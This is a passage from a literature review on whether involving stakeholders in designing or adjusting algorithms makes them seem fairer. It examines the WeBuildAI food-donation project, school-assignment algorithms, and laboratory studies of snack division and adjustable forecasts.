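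Other reviews are more favourable. Hwang and Thorn (1999), in *The effect of user engagement on system success*, pooled 25 studies and found moderate positive correlations between participation and several measures of success, including system quality, use and user satisfaction. Harris and Weistroffer, in *Does User Participation Lead to System Success?*, reviewed 14 more recent studies and called participation critical to success. This conclusion is stronger than the one He and King drew from almost six times as many studies. It is also hard to reconcile with earlier results, which McKeen and Guimaraes (1997), in *Successful Strategies for User Participation in Systems Development*, had already described as mixed. They took the inconsistency to mean that participation works better in some situations than in others.

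These correlations also leave the cause uncertain. A well-run project with a decent budget may both consult its users and produce good software. Users who like the finished system may also remember a larger role in designing it than they had. Random assignment rules out both explanations, so the doubts about Hunton's randomized experiments are a serious loss to the field.

### Participation when people are being judged

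Performance appraisal resembles algorithmic decision-making more closely than payroll software does, because the person taking part is the one being judged. Cawley, Keeping and Levy (1998), in *Participation in the Performance-Appraisal Process and Employee Reactions*, pooled 27 field studies covering 32 separate samples of employees. Employees who participated more in their appraisals tended to react better to them, and especially to be more satisfied. Participating to be heard was more closely related to most of these reactions than participating to change the result.

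Hunton and Beeler's clerks showed the opposite preference, responding best when they had influence. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. A clerk wants the software to work, and being listened to doesn't fix a bad input screen. An employee at an appraisal may care as much about whether her boss has noticed her work as about her rating, and she can learn that from the conversation whatever rating she gets.

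Some of the apparent benefit of participation may come from employees' relationship with their boss. A later meta-analysis by Pichler (2012), *The social context of performance appraisal and appraisal reactions*, found that employees' reactions were more strongly related to the quality of their relationship with the person rating them than to participation or the rating itself. Supervisors whom employees trust are probably also more likely to ask for their opinions, so in a study that measures only participation, the effect of the relationship could look like an effect of participation. This makes it harder to apply the appraisal findings to algorithms. A nurse has a relationship with her manager but not with a scheduling program, and inviting her to a design workshop will not necessarily improve that relationship.

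Appraisals also involve a different kind of participation. An employee at an appraisal usually discusses her own case. She does not normally help decide which qualities the firm will score or how much each will count, as people do when they help design an algorithm.

### From payroll screens to algorithms

The software in Hunton's experiments did not judge its users or divide anything among them. Most clerks presumably want clear fields, few keystrokes and no lost work from an input screen, so if one clerk's suggestion improves it, her colleagues benefit too. But in scheduling software, a rule that gives one nurse Christmas off makes another work that day. Participants in its design have to argue over who should lose, and some will lose the argument. Experiments on office software provide little evidence about how fair a system seems to the participants who lost.

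Outcome favourability is a problem here too. Clerks with real influence may have ended up with a screen that suited them better, and in Hunton and Price's experiment their satisfaction with the outcome rose with their influence.

The studies are also limited by what they measured. Hunton's newspaper and payroll experiments did include judgements of procedural fairness, but these were about how the project was run, and such ratings can rise simply because people had a chance to speak. Most of the pooled research measured satisfaction, use or productivity, none of which shows whether a person thinks a system treats people fairly. A nurse who thinks a schedule is unfair may still use it every day, and even work efficiently under it, because she has no alternative.

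Nearly all of this research also asked only the users. Payroll software affects the employees whose wages it calculates as well as the clerks who use it, and a screen the clerks like does not help an employee who cannot find out why her overtime is missing. When algorithms screen benefit claims or job applications, the question is usually whether the claimants or applicants think the system is fair.

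## Case studies in which stakeholders built the algorithm

People who claim that participatory design makes algorithms seem fairer most often cite a project at a Pittsburgh food charity. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how donors, volunteers, staff and the organisations that hand out the food spent a year building an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go. Because donations are scarce, a rule that helps one food pantry leaves less for another. In interviews afterwards, the participants said the process had made the algorithm fairer.

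### The charity's problem

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, takes surplus food from shops, caterers and school dining halls, and volunteers drive it to pantries, shelters and similar organisations. When a donor calls, an employee called a dispatcher chooses which organisation gets the food. On a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations, and tended to think first of organisations that had taken food recently. A fifth of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

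The charity wanted an algorithm to lighten this work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against distance. Donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient saves driving but favours organisations that need it less. Sending it to the poorest neighbourhoods means longer trips, which makes it harder for staff to find a driver. Lee and her co-authors wanted the people affected to decide how many extra miles a needier recipient justifies, because that is a question of values.

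The researchers recruited most participants through an email to the charity's contacts and paid them $10 an hour. The 23 participants were three staff members (everyone who oversaw the matching), eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together is counted as one volunteer. None of the participants had a background in programming.

### Turning opinions into a model

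The researchers first chose which facts about a recipient the algorithm would consider. In 2017 Lee, Kim and Lizarondo had studied what people connected with the charity thought was fair, and the researchers kept the factors those people had mentioned most often, if reliable data existed for them. These were travel time, the number of clients, the type of food, how recently and how often the organisation had received a donation, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might indicate the clients' race, age or gender.

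In the first session, each participant saw pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. One recipient might be ten minutes away in a fairly comfortable area, and the other forty minutes away in a poor one. Participants answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud.

The researchers then used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each factor. The model scores a recipient by adding up the weighted factors:

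score = (weight 1 × factor 1) + (weight 2 × factor 2) + …

People do not always choose consistently, so the model adds a random error to each score. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, a lecture by one of the project's co-authors, sets the variance of each error at ½. The difference between two scores then has a variance of 1, which gives

P(participant chooses A over B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

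where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose every factor runs from 0 to 1, and a volunteer's weights are 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time. Pantry A, with a poverty value of 0.8 and a travel value of 0.5, scores 1.1. Pantry B, with values of 0.4 and 0.2, scores 0.6. Since Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the model expects her to choose A 69 per cent of the time. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make her actual choices as likely as possible.

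In the second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor on paper, then tried the rules on a few pairs and adjusted them. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons so the researchers could retrain their learned models.

In the third session, participants compared their two models without knowing which was which, and picked the one that better represented their beliefs. Ten of the 15 who reached this session chose the learned model. Participants had also answered 50 new comparisons, which tested how well each model predicted their choices. Averaged over the 14 people whose results were published, the learned models predicted 83 per cent of answers correctly and the handwritten rules 78 per cent. But for one volunteer the learned model was right only 56 per cent of the time, little better than chance, while her own rules were right 80 per cent.

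The same person could also express different values under the two methods. One staff member's comparisons reminded her of real deliveries, and the model learned from them emphasised travel time, while her handwritten rules favoured poor neighbourhoods. She chose the learned model because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A man from a shelter kept his handwritten rules, even though they predicted 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He believed that policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case choices.

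The researchers' choice of method therefore influenced what participants appeared to want. Participants could at least compare both versions of their views and choose between them, except for the eight who dropped out early. The learned models of those eight still counted in the final algorithm.

### How the models voted

For each donation, every participant's model ranks the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the Borda rule. If there are m recipients, the first in each ranking gets m − 1 points, the second gets m − 2, and the last gets none. The recipient with the most points overall wins.

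Participants also had to decide how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought that the groups should have different weights. On average they gave 46 per cent of the vote to the charity's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Even the donors thought donors should have the least say, or tie for the least, because they are not involved once the food leaves the building.

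Here is an invented example with one model for each group and three possible recipients: a nearby pantry, a shelter a little further away, and a distant pantry in a very poor area.

| Group (votes) | Nearby pantry | Shelter | Distant pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisations (24) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers (19) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Donors (11) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total with equal votes | 3 | 5 | 4 |
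| Total with weighted votes | 111 | 119 | 70 |

The shelter's weighted total is (46 × 1) + (24 × 1) + (19 × 2) + (11 × 1) = 119. It wins because no group put it last, even though only the volunteers put it first. If each group could vote only for its favourite, the nearby pantry would win with the staff's 46 votes. Under the Borda rule, the weights still lift the nearby pantry from last place to second.

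The real weights gave individual staff members a lot of power. Three employees shared 46 votes, or about 15 each, while eight people from recipient organisations shared 24, or three each. Participants chose this arrangement, reasoning that staff ran the service and knew most about it.

The software shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-scoring recipients and how each group ranked them, and the dispatcher makes the final choice. Participants had process control, while the charity kept outcome control. Almost all participants were glad that a person would make the final decision. One staff member said that a computer would never know which organisation loves peaches because it makes peach pies.

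It is also unclear whether a model can stand in for a person in thousands of votes that the person never sees. *Social Choice and AI* proves that errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options if their true Borda scores are far enough apart. But the theorem assumes that errors vary randomly around each person's true ranking, and real errors may lean in one direction. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) covers four public consultations with nearly 90,000 participants, where models have to fill in the many votes that people did not cast. Models that predicted individual votes accurately could still badly misrepresent where people agreed and what particular groups wanted, and no existing method avoided the problem. If the food charity's models had underestimated how much weight every volunteer gave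 to poverty, recruiting more volunteers would not have corrected the error.

### What participants thought of it

In the last session, participants tried out the software, saw how their model compared with each group's average, and gave an interview. Lee and colleagues report that all of them thought the algorithm was fairer and trusted both it and the charity more, because the charity had made fairness a priority, welcomed new ideas and included several groups. One volunteer compared it favourably with "somebody sitting at a desk trying to figure it out on their own". A manager at a recipient organisation said that the algorithm would be fair only "if you took the average of everybody", because her experience was subjective.

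Eight participants also became more sympathetic to the charity, and four of these had realised how hard it was to choose between similar recipients. Four said the project made them keener to work with the charity. These reactions fit the group-value account, which holds that people take an invitation to contribute as a sign of respect.

A volunteer in her twenties, whom the paper calls V6, had a more mixed reaction. She cared most about poverty, income and access to food, but she saw from the charts that the charity's staff gave much more weight to travel time and the date of the last donation. She concluded that the staff held different principles and trusted the charity less, though she still called the algorithm "fair" because many people had created it together. She also wondered whether other participants had put as much thought into their models as she had.

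V6's case is hard to reconcile with the report that everyone came to trust the charity more. Perhaps she welcomed its decision to consult people, then lost some of that trust when she saw the staff's priorities. If she had been surveyed only on whether the algorithm was fair, she would have counted as a success. Her worry also had a practical basis, since the staff's models accounted for nearly half the votes. Seeing other people's views reassured most participants, who were pleased that everyone cared about need, but it can also reveal a disagreement that someone would otherwise have missed.

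D2, who managed a school's dining service, thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. His influence over it mattered little. He said that he would judge other algorithms by "how it was developed and who's behind it". Similarly, research on performance appraisals has found that employees' reactions depend more on their relationship with the person rating them than on how much they participate. If D2 is typical, nurses at a hospital that adopted the same software and voting rule could respond less favorably, because they would not have spent a year meeting with the researchers.

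Another volunteer, V1, had doubted that an algorithm could help with such complicated decisions. He came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing the work that went into his models and how well they predicted his answers. His change of mind seems to be about the algorithm's competence, and he might have reached the same view by watching a good demonstration of someone else's algorithm.

### What the algorithm would have done with the food

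Lee and colleagues also tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They compared the dispatchers' actual choices with the algorithm's first choices. One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if a single organisation gets them all. It is half the average difference between organisations, as a percentage of the average number of donations:

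Gini = 100 × (average difference between two organisations) ÷ (2 × average number of donations)

The average difference covers every ordered pair, including each organisation paired with itself. If one pantry receives one donation and another receives three, the average difference is 1 and the average number of donations is 2, so their index is 25.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
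| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the lower half of organisations | About 5% | About 20% |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The charity had feared that distributing food more equally would mean longer drives, but the simulation suggests that it need not. This is good for the charity but weaker evidence for participation, because when Lee and colleagues picked recipients at random, the Gini index was 32, which is lower (more equal) than the participants' algorithm achieved. Almost any method that did not rely on a busy dispatcher's memory would probably have spread the food more evenly. The participants' values show up more clearly in the poverty figures, because random choice would not favour poor areas.

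Nobody tested an algorithm that experts had written alone from the same eight factors, and it might have done just as well. The simulation also included only some of the constraints that dispatchers face, such as opening hours and the kinds of food an organisation accepts.

The charity's later software seems to have kept the factors and dropped the voting. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes Suggested Nonprofits, a tool now in use at 412 Food Rescue, and traces it to research with Min Kyung Lee and a colleague. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received a donation recently. The description doesn't mention models of individual stakeholders. The tool also omits data on food insecurity, which are incomplete across the regions it serves, although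 need was central to what participants in the original project wanted.

In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, writing on behalf of the same organisation, says that sites in the lowest quarter for donations have since doubled the number they receive. That is encouraging, but some of those sites had probably just had an unusually quiet period and would have received more food anyway. Neither account includes a survey of whether the recipients think the new system is fair.

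### Why the interviews are weak evidence

The project had no comparison group, since everyone who gave a final opinion had helped build the algorithm. The researchers also did not ask participants to rate its fairness on a scale before and after. People who say a process changed their minds are partly guessing what they would otherwise have thought.

The participants had also volunteered, by answering an email from a charity they already supported or depended on. The interviewers belonged to the team that had designed the process, and few people would tell a researcher they liked, after a year of meetings, that the result was unfair. Participants who had dropped out missed the final interviews.

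The comments suggest several possible causes that the project could not separate. Participants had influence, learned how algorithms work, received attention from researchers and saw that the charity took fairness seriously. To tell these apart, a researcher could randomly assign people to build models that affect the algorithm's decisions, to build models they know will not, or to spend the same amount of time learning about a finished algorithm. If all three groups found the algorithm equally fair, influence would not be the explanation.

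The interviews also took place before the algorithm had allocated any real food, so participants had approved of the procedure without experiencing its results. One participant worked at a pantry that served 500 people a month in a neighbourhood with a poverty rate of 5 per cent. Rules that favour poor areas might well send this pantry less food, and its staff could then feel differently about the algorithm.

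Most importantly, the people who eat the food took no part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally do not know where a pantry's food comes from, and that privacy rules prevented the charity from having their contact details. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. The project shows that people who donate, deliver and distribute food can come to see an algorithm as fair, but it does not show that clients, who have the most at stake, would agree. The researchers acknowledged this and planned to include clients in later work.

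### Choosing from someone else's list

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that asking people for their preferences is not enough to give them a say. Their example is the algorithm that San Francisco used to assign children to schools. Families ranked as many of the city's 72 public elementary schools as they liked, and the algorithm was designed to place each child as high on the family's list as possible. City officials hoped the system would reduce segregation, but it made segregation worse, and in 2018 the school board voted to replace it.

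Robertson and Salehi argue that such systems rest on three mistaken assumptions, one of which is that people already have fixed preferences to collect. In interviews, parents described long searches through confusing information, and many relied on friends' opinions. Well-off white parents said their peers strongly preferred a few schools they regarded as the best, and such schools tend to have more white and well-off pupils. The parents' lists of schools therefore reflected who they knew as well as what each school offered.

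The systems also treat a family's ranking as a full account of what it wants. A parent without a car or a school bus may rank a mediocre local school first because she can't get her child to a better one. San Francisco's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted good programmes in the neighbourhoods where underserved children already lived, which families could not request by ranking existing schools.

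Finally, they assume that satisfying as many individual preferences as possible is best for the group as a whole. Robertson and Salehi point out that San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had gone to their first choice.

San Francisco's parents ranked schools for their own children and had no say in how the algorithm worked, whereas the food charity's participants judged what would be fair to other people, and their answers became the algorithm's rules. Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can build trust where people have fairly equal power, and cite *WeBuildAI* in support. They also recommend giving families influence over the rules, like the charity's participants had, for example by letting them rank the reasons for giving some children priority.

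Still, part of the objection also applies to the charity. Participants compared pairs of pantries, which let them give poverty more weight but not propose buying a van or asking clients what food they wanted. When Lee and colleagues asked about alternatives to the Borda rule, three participants struggled to think of any. One said that he did not know what else to do, "so I'm okay with it." This is a kind of acceptance, but it is weak evidence about whether he would have preferred another rule.

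The assumption of fixed preferences is the easiest to address, because the process can allow for change. Delgado and colleagues quote a practitioner on a different resource-allocation project who saw participants start out wanting resources near their own homes, then begin to consider poverty and income as they worked through the comparisons. By the end, many had quite different priorities. The charity's participants could likewise revise their rules and retrain their models. Revising helps people work out what they think, but a model becomes outdated whenever its owner changes her mind again.

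Other research suggests that people want more expressive ways to take part. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (2026), 32 of 47 participants preferred fairness criteria they had defined themselves, though some found it hard to say what fairness meant to them. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) compared six kinds of ballot for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. People recommended the ballots that best expressed their preferences, almost regardless of how easy they were to use.

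Procaccia's reply is more technical, and he calls it generative social choice. An AI model reads what participants have written and drafts new statements that a given group should find satisfactory, while a second procedure estimates how satisfied each person would be. Hospital nurses could then write about their shifts in their own words and end up voting on a rule that nobody had thought of at the start. This would widen the list of options but also give more power to whoever chooses and instructs the AI model. Robertson and Salehi themselves propose public discussion, in which people can question the list itself. They want it to take little time and to come with help such as transport and childcare, so that the best-resourced families do not dominate.

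### Newer projects and what they measured

More recent projects have involved stakeholders in other parts of algorithm design, but they provide little evidence about perceived fairness because they did not measure it among participants.

In *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) worked with Kiva, a nonprofit whose website lets people lend as little as $25 to borrowers around the world. Kiva's algorithms recommend loans to lenders, so they affect which borrowers get funded. Nine employees from five departments joined one of three online workshops, each lasting two hours over two sessions. They discussed what a fair page of search results or a fair marketing email would look like.

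The employees disagreed about how far Kiva should intervene. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions on the page, as a farmers' market rotates its stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders which loans deserved their money. Each workshop still agreed on three indicators of fairness. The most popular were the number of returning lenders and the funding rates of loans that are about to expire or almost fully funded. But nobody could predict how improving one indicator would affect the others.

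The researchers did not ask whether taking part made Kiva's recommendations seem fairer to the employees. They proposed that Kiva collect feedback on perceived fairness, though participants found it difficult to say how. One employee mentioned lenders who had lost money without understanding the risk, and who probably thought that unfair. Neither lenders nor borrowers attended, so employees spoke for them, as at the food charity. The researchers had no access to lenders' details, and they expected problems of language, logistics and ethics in reaching borrowers in dozens of countries.

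In *Preventing Harmful Data Practices by using Participatory Input*, Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) gave the public a say in technical choices that developers usually make alone. The 517 participants, recruited through a music website, first played a game in which they guessed which songs an AI had made. They then read about a hypothetical system for predicting whether low-income Americans have public health insurance. They chose which racial groups' data to use, whether the model should consider race and sex, how to process income, and whether to use a simple or a complex model. These options allow 511 × 4 × 4 × 2 = 16,352 different models.

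The researchers built all these models and compared their accuracy and how far their error rates differed between racial groups. The most popular combination did well on both measures. It used data from every group, all the available features, unprocessed income figures and the complex model. However, the second most popular answer to the question about racial groups was to use data only from white people. Simson and colleagues suspect that their introductory text may have influenced some participants. A majority vote would have rejected this option here, but the result is a reason not to adopt whatever the public prefers.

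In this study, "fairness" means statistical fairness. Participants did not rate how fair the system seemed, and most would never have been subject to it, since the system was imaginary and many of them lived outside the United States. Every question let them suggest an alternative to the fixed list, and a few wrote detailed proposals. The study shows that members of the public can make reasonable technical choices, but it does not test whether making those choices changes their opinion of the result.

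Some projects called participatory do not need participants. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes software that scores each possible decision from every stakeholder's point of view and then looks for a compromise. The scores can come from real stakeholders, or the researchers can synthesise them. A compromise between synthetic borrowers and a synthetic bank might be sensible, but no borrower would have been consulted, so the psychological explanations for why participation makes a system seem fairer would not apply.

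Involving people in design does not guarantee that they will have a system to judge. For *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*, Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) ran two workshops in which 14 members of the public, including students, priests and retirees, imagined future AI agents and built models of them from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, charities and AI research discussed whether the ideas were feasible. The researchers recruited new people for each workshop, so those who had invented the agents did not hear that discussion. No participants had a finished system to judge, and the researchers report no measure of perceived fairness. They also found it difficult to turn the models into plans for working software.

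## Laboratory studies in which people change an algorithm or its results

The food charity project had no before-and-after ratings of fairness, but Lee and colleagues collected ratings at each stage of a laboratory study from the same year, *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*. Participants used an algorithm to divide real food, and thought the division fairer once they could overrule it. In other experiments, people adjusted a model's forecasts or chose how to train it.

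Unlike the case studies, these studies report quantitative results, and some use random assignment. But most let people change a result without involving them in designing the rule behind it, and most measured willingness to use an algorithm rather than perceived fairness.

### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

A city office in the United States had asked Lee's research group for a tool that non-profits could use to share out donated food. To try out ideas for it, the researchers recruited 71 people in 23 groups of two to seven, mostly through a university website and campus flyers. Each group divided snacks and drinks worth $1 to $5 each, and everyone kept what they were given.

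The groups used Spliddit, a free website that Ariel Procaccia and his students built for dividing rent, chores and goods. Each person spreads 1,000 points over the items to show how much she wants each one. Her score for a division is the number of points she gave to the items she receives, and the algorithm looks for the division with the largest product of scores:

person 1's score × person 2's score × …

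If anyone scores zero, the product is zero, so the algorithm avoids leaving people with nothing they want. It does not aim for equal scores, however. Suppose Ana gives 500 points to a chocolate bar, 400 to crisps and 100 to a drink, while Ben gives them 400, 100 and 500. These are the three divisions with the highest products:

| Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana's score | Ben's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
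| Chocolate and crisps | Drink | 900 | 500 | 450,000 |
| Crisps | Chocolate and drink | 400 | 900 | 360,000 |
| Chocolate | Crisps and drink | 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

The algorithm would choose the first. Someone who cares most about equality would choose the third, and at least one participant made this objection.

Every session had the same three phases. Participants first entered their points without talking to each other, saw who got what, and rated the result. The researchers then explained the algorithm step by step and showed a table of everyone's points and items, and participants rated the result again. In the last phase, each person could click on the table to try out a division that seemed fairer. The group then discussed the division at a shared screen, changed it if they wanted to, and gave a third set of ratings. Each time, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed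 that their own share was fair and that the overall result was fair for the group.

### How the ratings moved

Lee and colleagues split participants by their first rating. One set had given the result a 6 or 7 ("fair" or "very fair"), and the other had given it 5 or less. The paper reports averages for each set after every phase, but gives averages for everyone only at the start. The later ones are easy to work out by weighting each set by its size. For people's own shares after the explanation, the sum is

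(44 × 5.89 + 27 × 4.04) ÷ 71 ≈ 5.19

The same method reproduces the two starting averages in the paper, 5.38 and 4.79.

| What people rated | People | At the start | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, first rated 6 or 7 | 44 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, first rated 5 or less | 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| **Own share, everyone** | 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
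| Group result, first rated 6 or 7 | 28 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group result, first rated 5 or less | 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| **Group result, everyone** | 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The rows for everyone are safer to interpret, because sorting people by their first answer can create apparent changes in opinion. For example, a participant whose settled opinion of her share is 5.5 might answer 5 or 6 depending on her mood. If she first says 5, she joins the low set, and her next answer can only stay the same or go up. The reverse is true if she first says 6 and joins the high set. This effect, called regression to the mean, tends to raise the low set's average and lower the high set's even if nobody changes their mind.

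The ratings after the explanation follow this pattern. For people's own shares, the low set rose by 0.48 and the high set fell by 0.61. Lee and colleagues concluded that the explanation made the result seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. They may be right, since participants gave sensible reasons for changing their minds in both directions. Some were relieved that a companion had really wanted the item he got. Others had assumed that everyone received their first choice, and were unhappy to learn otherwise. But the split averages alone do not show that the explanation had these opposing effects. Across all 71 people, average ratings barely changed, falling by 0.2 for people's own shares and rising by 0.25 for the group result.

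The last phase made a bigger difference, raising the average rating by about 0.8 for people's own shares and 0.9 for the group result. Regression to the mean cannot explain a rise across the whole sample. The first ratings of people's own shares had a standard deviation of 1.75, so an average of 71 such ratings has a standard error of about 0.2, which gives a rough idea of how much it could vary by chance. Members of a group had just talked to each other, so their ratings were not independent, but even if each group counts as a single opinion, the standard error is a little under 0.4.

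Nearly all of the lasting gain from control came from people who had been less content with their share at the start. The 44 people who liked their share from the start had no lasting gain, partly because they had little room to go higher. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit of control when they describe it as universal.

### Why ratings rose when few results changed

Only five of the 23 groups (22 per cent) changed the algorithm's division. If those groups were of average size, they had about 15 members in total, who would have had to raise their ratings by around four points each to produce the whole increase. So people who kept exactly the same food almost certainly came to see the division as fairer too, and a better result cannot explain why they did.

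The last phase gave participants several things besides the power to change a result, so we can't conclude that this power alone made the result seem fairer. That explanation would fit the earlier finding that the opportunity to speak predicted fairness ratings but actually speaking did not.

Having control let some people learn how hard the problem was. In the interviews, 17 people said that they had tried other divisions and realised that the algorithm's might be the best available. One woman moved items around and found that every alternative lowered the total score. Another said that trying to change the division "makes you even more solid about admitting the result". A printed list of the alternatives might have worked as well, without giving them any control.

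The last phase was also the first time participants had talked to each other about the division. Forty-five of them said the discussion gave them a deeper understanding of what others wanted, and 26 mentioned the human acknowledgement. One participant decided that someone should definitely have an item after learning that she wanted it for her flight. Another had complained that the algorithm's result "never really felt fair" because he had not been able to tell people what he wanted, and he felt better once they talked. This fits the group-value account, and the Swedish school experiments likewise found that discussion can make a decision seem fairer to people who have no power over it.

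Repeating the questions may also have affected the ratings. Participants answered the same questions three times in about an hour and could probably guess what results the researchers hoped for. In the last phase, the researchers also invited them to fix anything unfair, and a person who has just declined to change a division may feel obliged to call it fair. Repetition alone does not explain the results very well, since people's ratings of their own shares did not rise the second time. But the explanation revealed some unequal scores, which could have lowered those ratings enough to hide a rise caused by repetition.

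The study cannot separate these causes because every group went through the phases in the same order and there was no control group. No group discussed the result without being able to change it, or could change it without getting the explanation. A better test would give every group the same table and discussion but let only a randomly chosen half change the division. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the study used a single low-stakes decision and measured the same people throughout, and recommend testing other designs.

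The groups that kept the algorithm's division were not always happy with it, either. In one, a participant wanted to give his only item to someone who valued it more, and she was willing to take it. A third member pointed out that this would lower the giver's score, which made the recipient uncomfortable, and the group kept the division as it was. Eleven people said it was hard to go against the algorithm's numbers. Seven found it hard to admit they were unhappy when their own points implied they should be satisfied.

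### When people blame themselves

Some participants thought the result fairer because they no longer held the algorithm responsible for it. The table of points showed them how their own choices had affected what they got. Forty-two people mentioned this, and 12 concluded that a poor result was the participants' fault; one said, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault".

People who blamed themselves for their results put too little of the blame on the system. Some had spread their points widely and others had put nearly all of them on one or two items, and these strategies affected who got what. One man did not think strategy should make so much difference. A better form, or advice on filling it in, might have helped people who had guessed wrong, but people who blame themselves are unlikely to ask for either.

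Taking part in a system can therefore lead people to rate it as fairer because they blame themselves, rather than the system, for bad results. Suppose a hospital asks nurses to rank their shifts on a confusing form. A nurse who gets six nights in a row may think she filled it in badly and rate the schedule as fair. Lee and colleagues say that whether this shift in responsibility is desirable depends on how well the algorithm performs. They also warn that letting people explore alternatives could create an illusion of fairness.

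### Forecasts that people can adjust

A larger set of experiments concerns algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on algorithms even when the algorithms outperform them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a maths test and earned more money for accurate answers. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average.

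In the first experiment, 288 people came to a university laboratory. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent did. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47 per cent of those offered the fixed model chose it. The share was 71 per cent when people could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent when the limit was five, and 68 per cent when it was two, so the size of the limit hardly mattered. People who chose an adjustable model changed its forecasts by only about half as much as they were allowed to.

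These results provide little evidence about perceived fairness, because the participants were betting on a model's accuracy, and the students being judged had no say and never knew about the experiment.

The interests of users and decision subjects can also conflict. A ward manager who could adjust a program's predictions of which nurses will miss a shift might be happier to use it. The nurses would gain no control, and might trust the program less if they suspected her of having favourites.

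The third experiment comes closest to measuring a fairness judgement, because Dietvorst and colleagues asked 818 people how satisfied they were with the forecasting process. They randomly assigned participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or adjust them freely. Participants who could make changes were more satisfied, with no detectable difference between those with limited and unlimited freedom. They gave these ratings before learning how well they had done, so better results cannot explain their satisfaction. Those who adjusted the forecasts freely also did slightly worse than those who could not change them. People can evidently prefer a process that gives them some control even when it produces worse results. However, the experiment measured satisfaction rather than fairness, and a bad forecast cost participants only a few cents.

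People also preferred to have some control over forecasts made by another person. The option to adjust forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share of people who used them from 21 to 41 per cent when they came from a person, and from 46 to 69 per cent when they came from a model. The effect therefore seems to come from having the final say over any imperfect adviser, human or machine.

Later work partly supports these findings. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) preregistered a study with a different task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. Of the participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 51.1 per cent chose it when they could not change its predictions, and 73.9 per cent when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The second experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues found the same gap of 23 points. *Interaction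 Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, found that attempts to reduce algorithm aversion had a small effect overall (0.23 standard deviations). Changes to the setting in which people use an algorithm worked best (0.55).

Bohlen and colleagues also showed half of their 280 participants charts of how the model worked. The charts made no significant difference to whether people used the model (63.9 per cent did with the charts and 60.2 per cent without), and the option to adjust forecasts helped about as much either way. The food-division study similarly found little overall change after the explanation and a clear rise after the chance to intervene. However, Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed around 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw, and they did not check whether participants had studied the charts. Explanations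 may therefore have small benefits that neither study could detect.

*Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that recent work also disputes the idea that people are reluctant by default to let machines decide. If many people have no such reluctance, an increase in use is even weaker evidence that control makes algorithms seem fairer.

### Choosing how a model is trained

The experiments on adjustable forecasts tested outcome control, since the model was finished before participants saw it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in another paper called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared outcome control with process control. Some of their online participants could choose which type of algorithm would learn from the data, and some could change which facts it would consider. This study is closer to participatory design than the others in this line of research, because participants could affect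 how the model worked and not just change its output.

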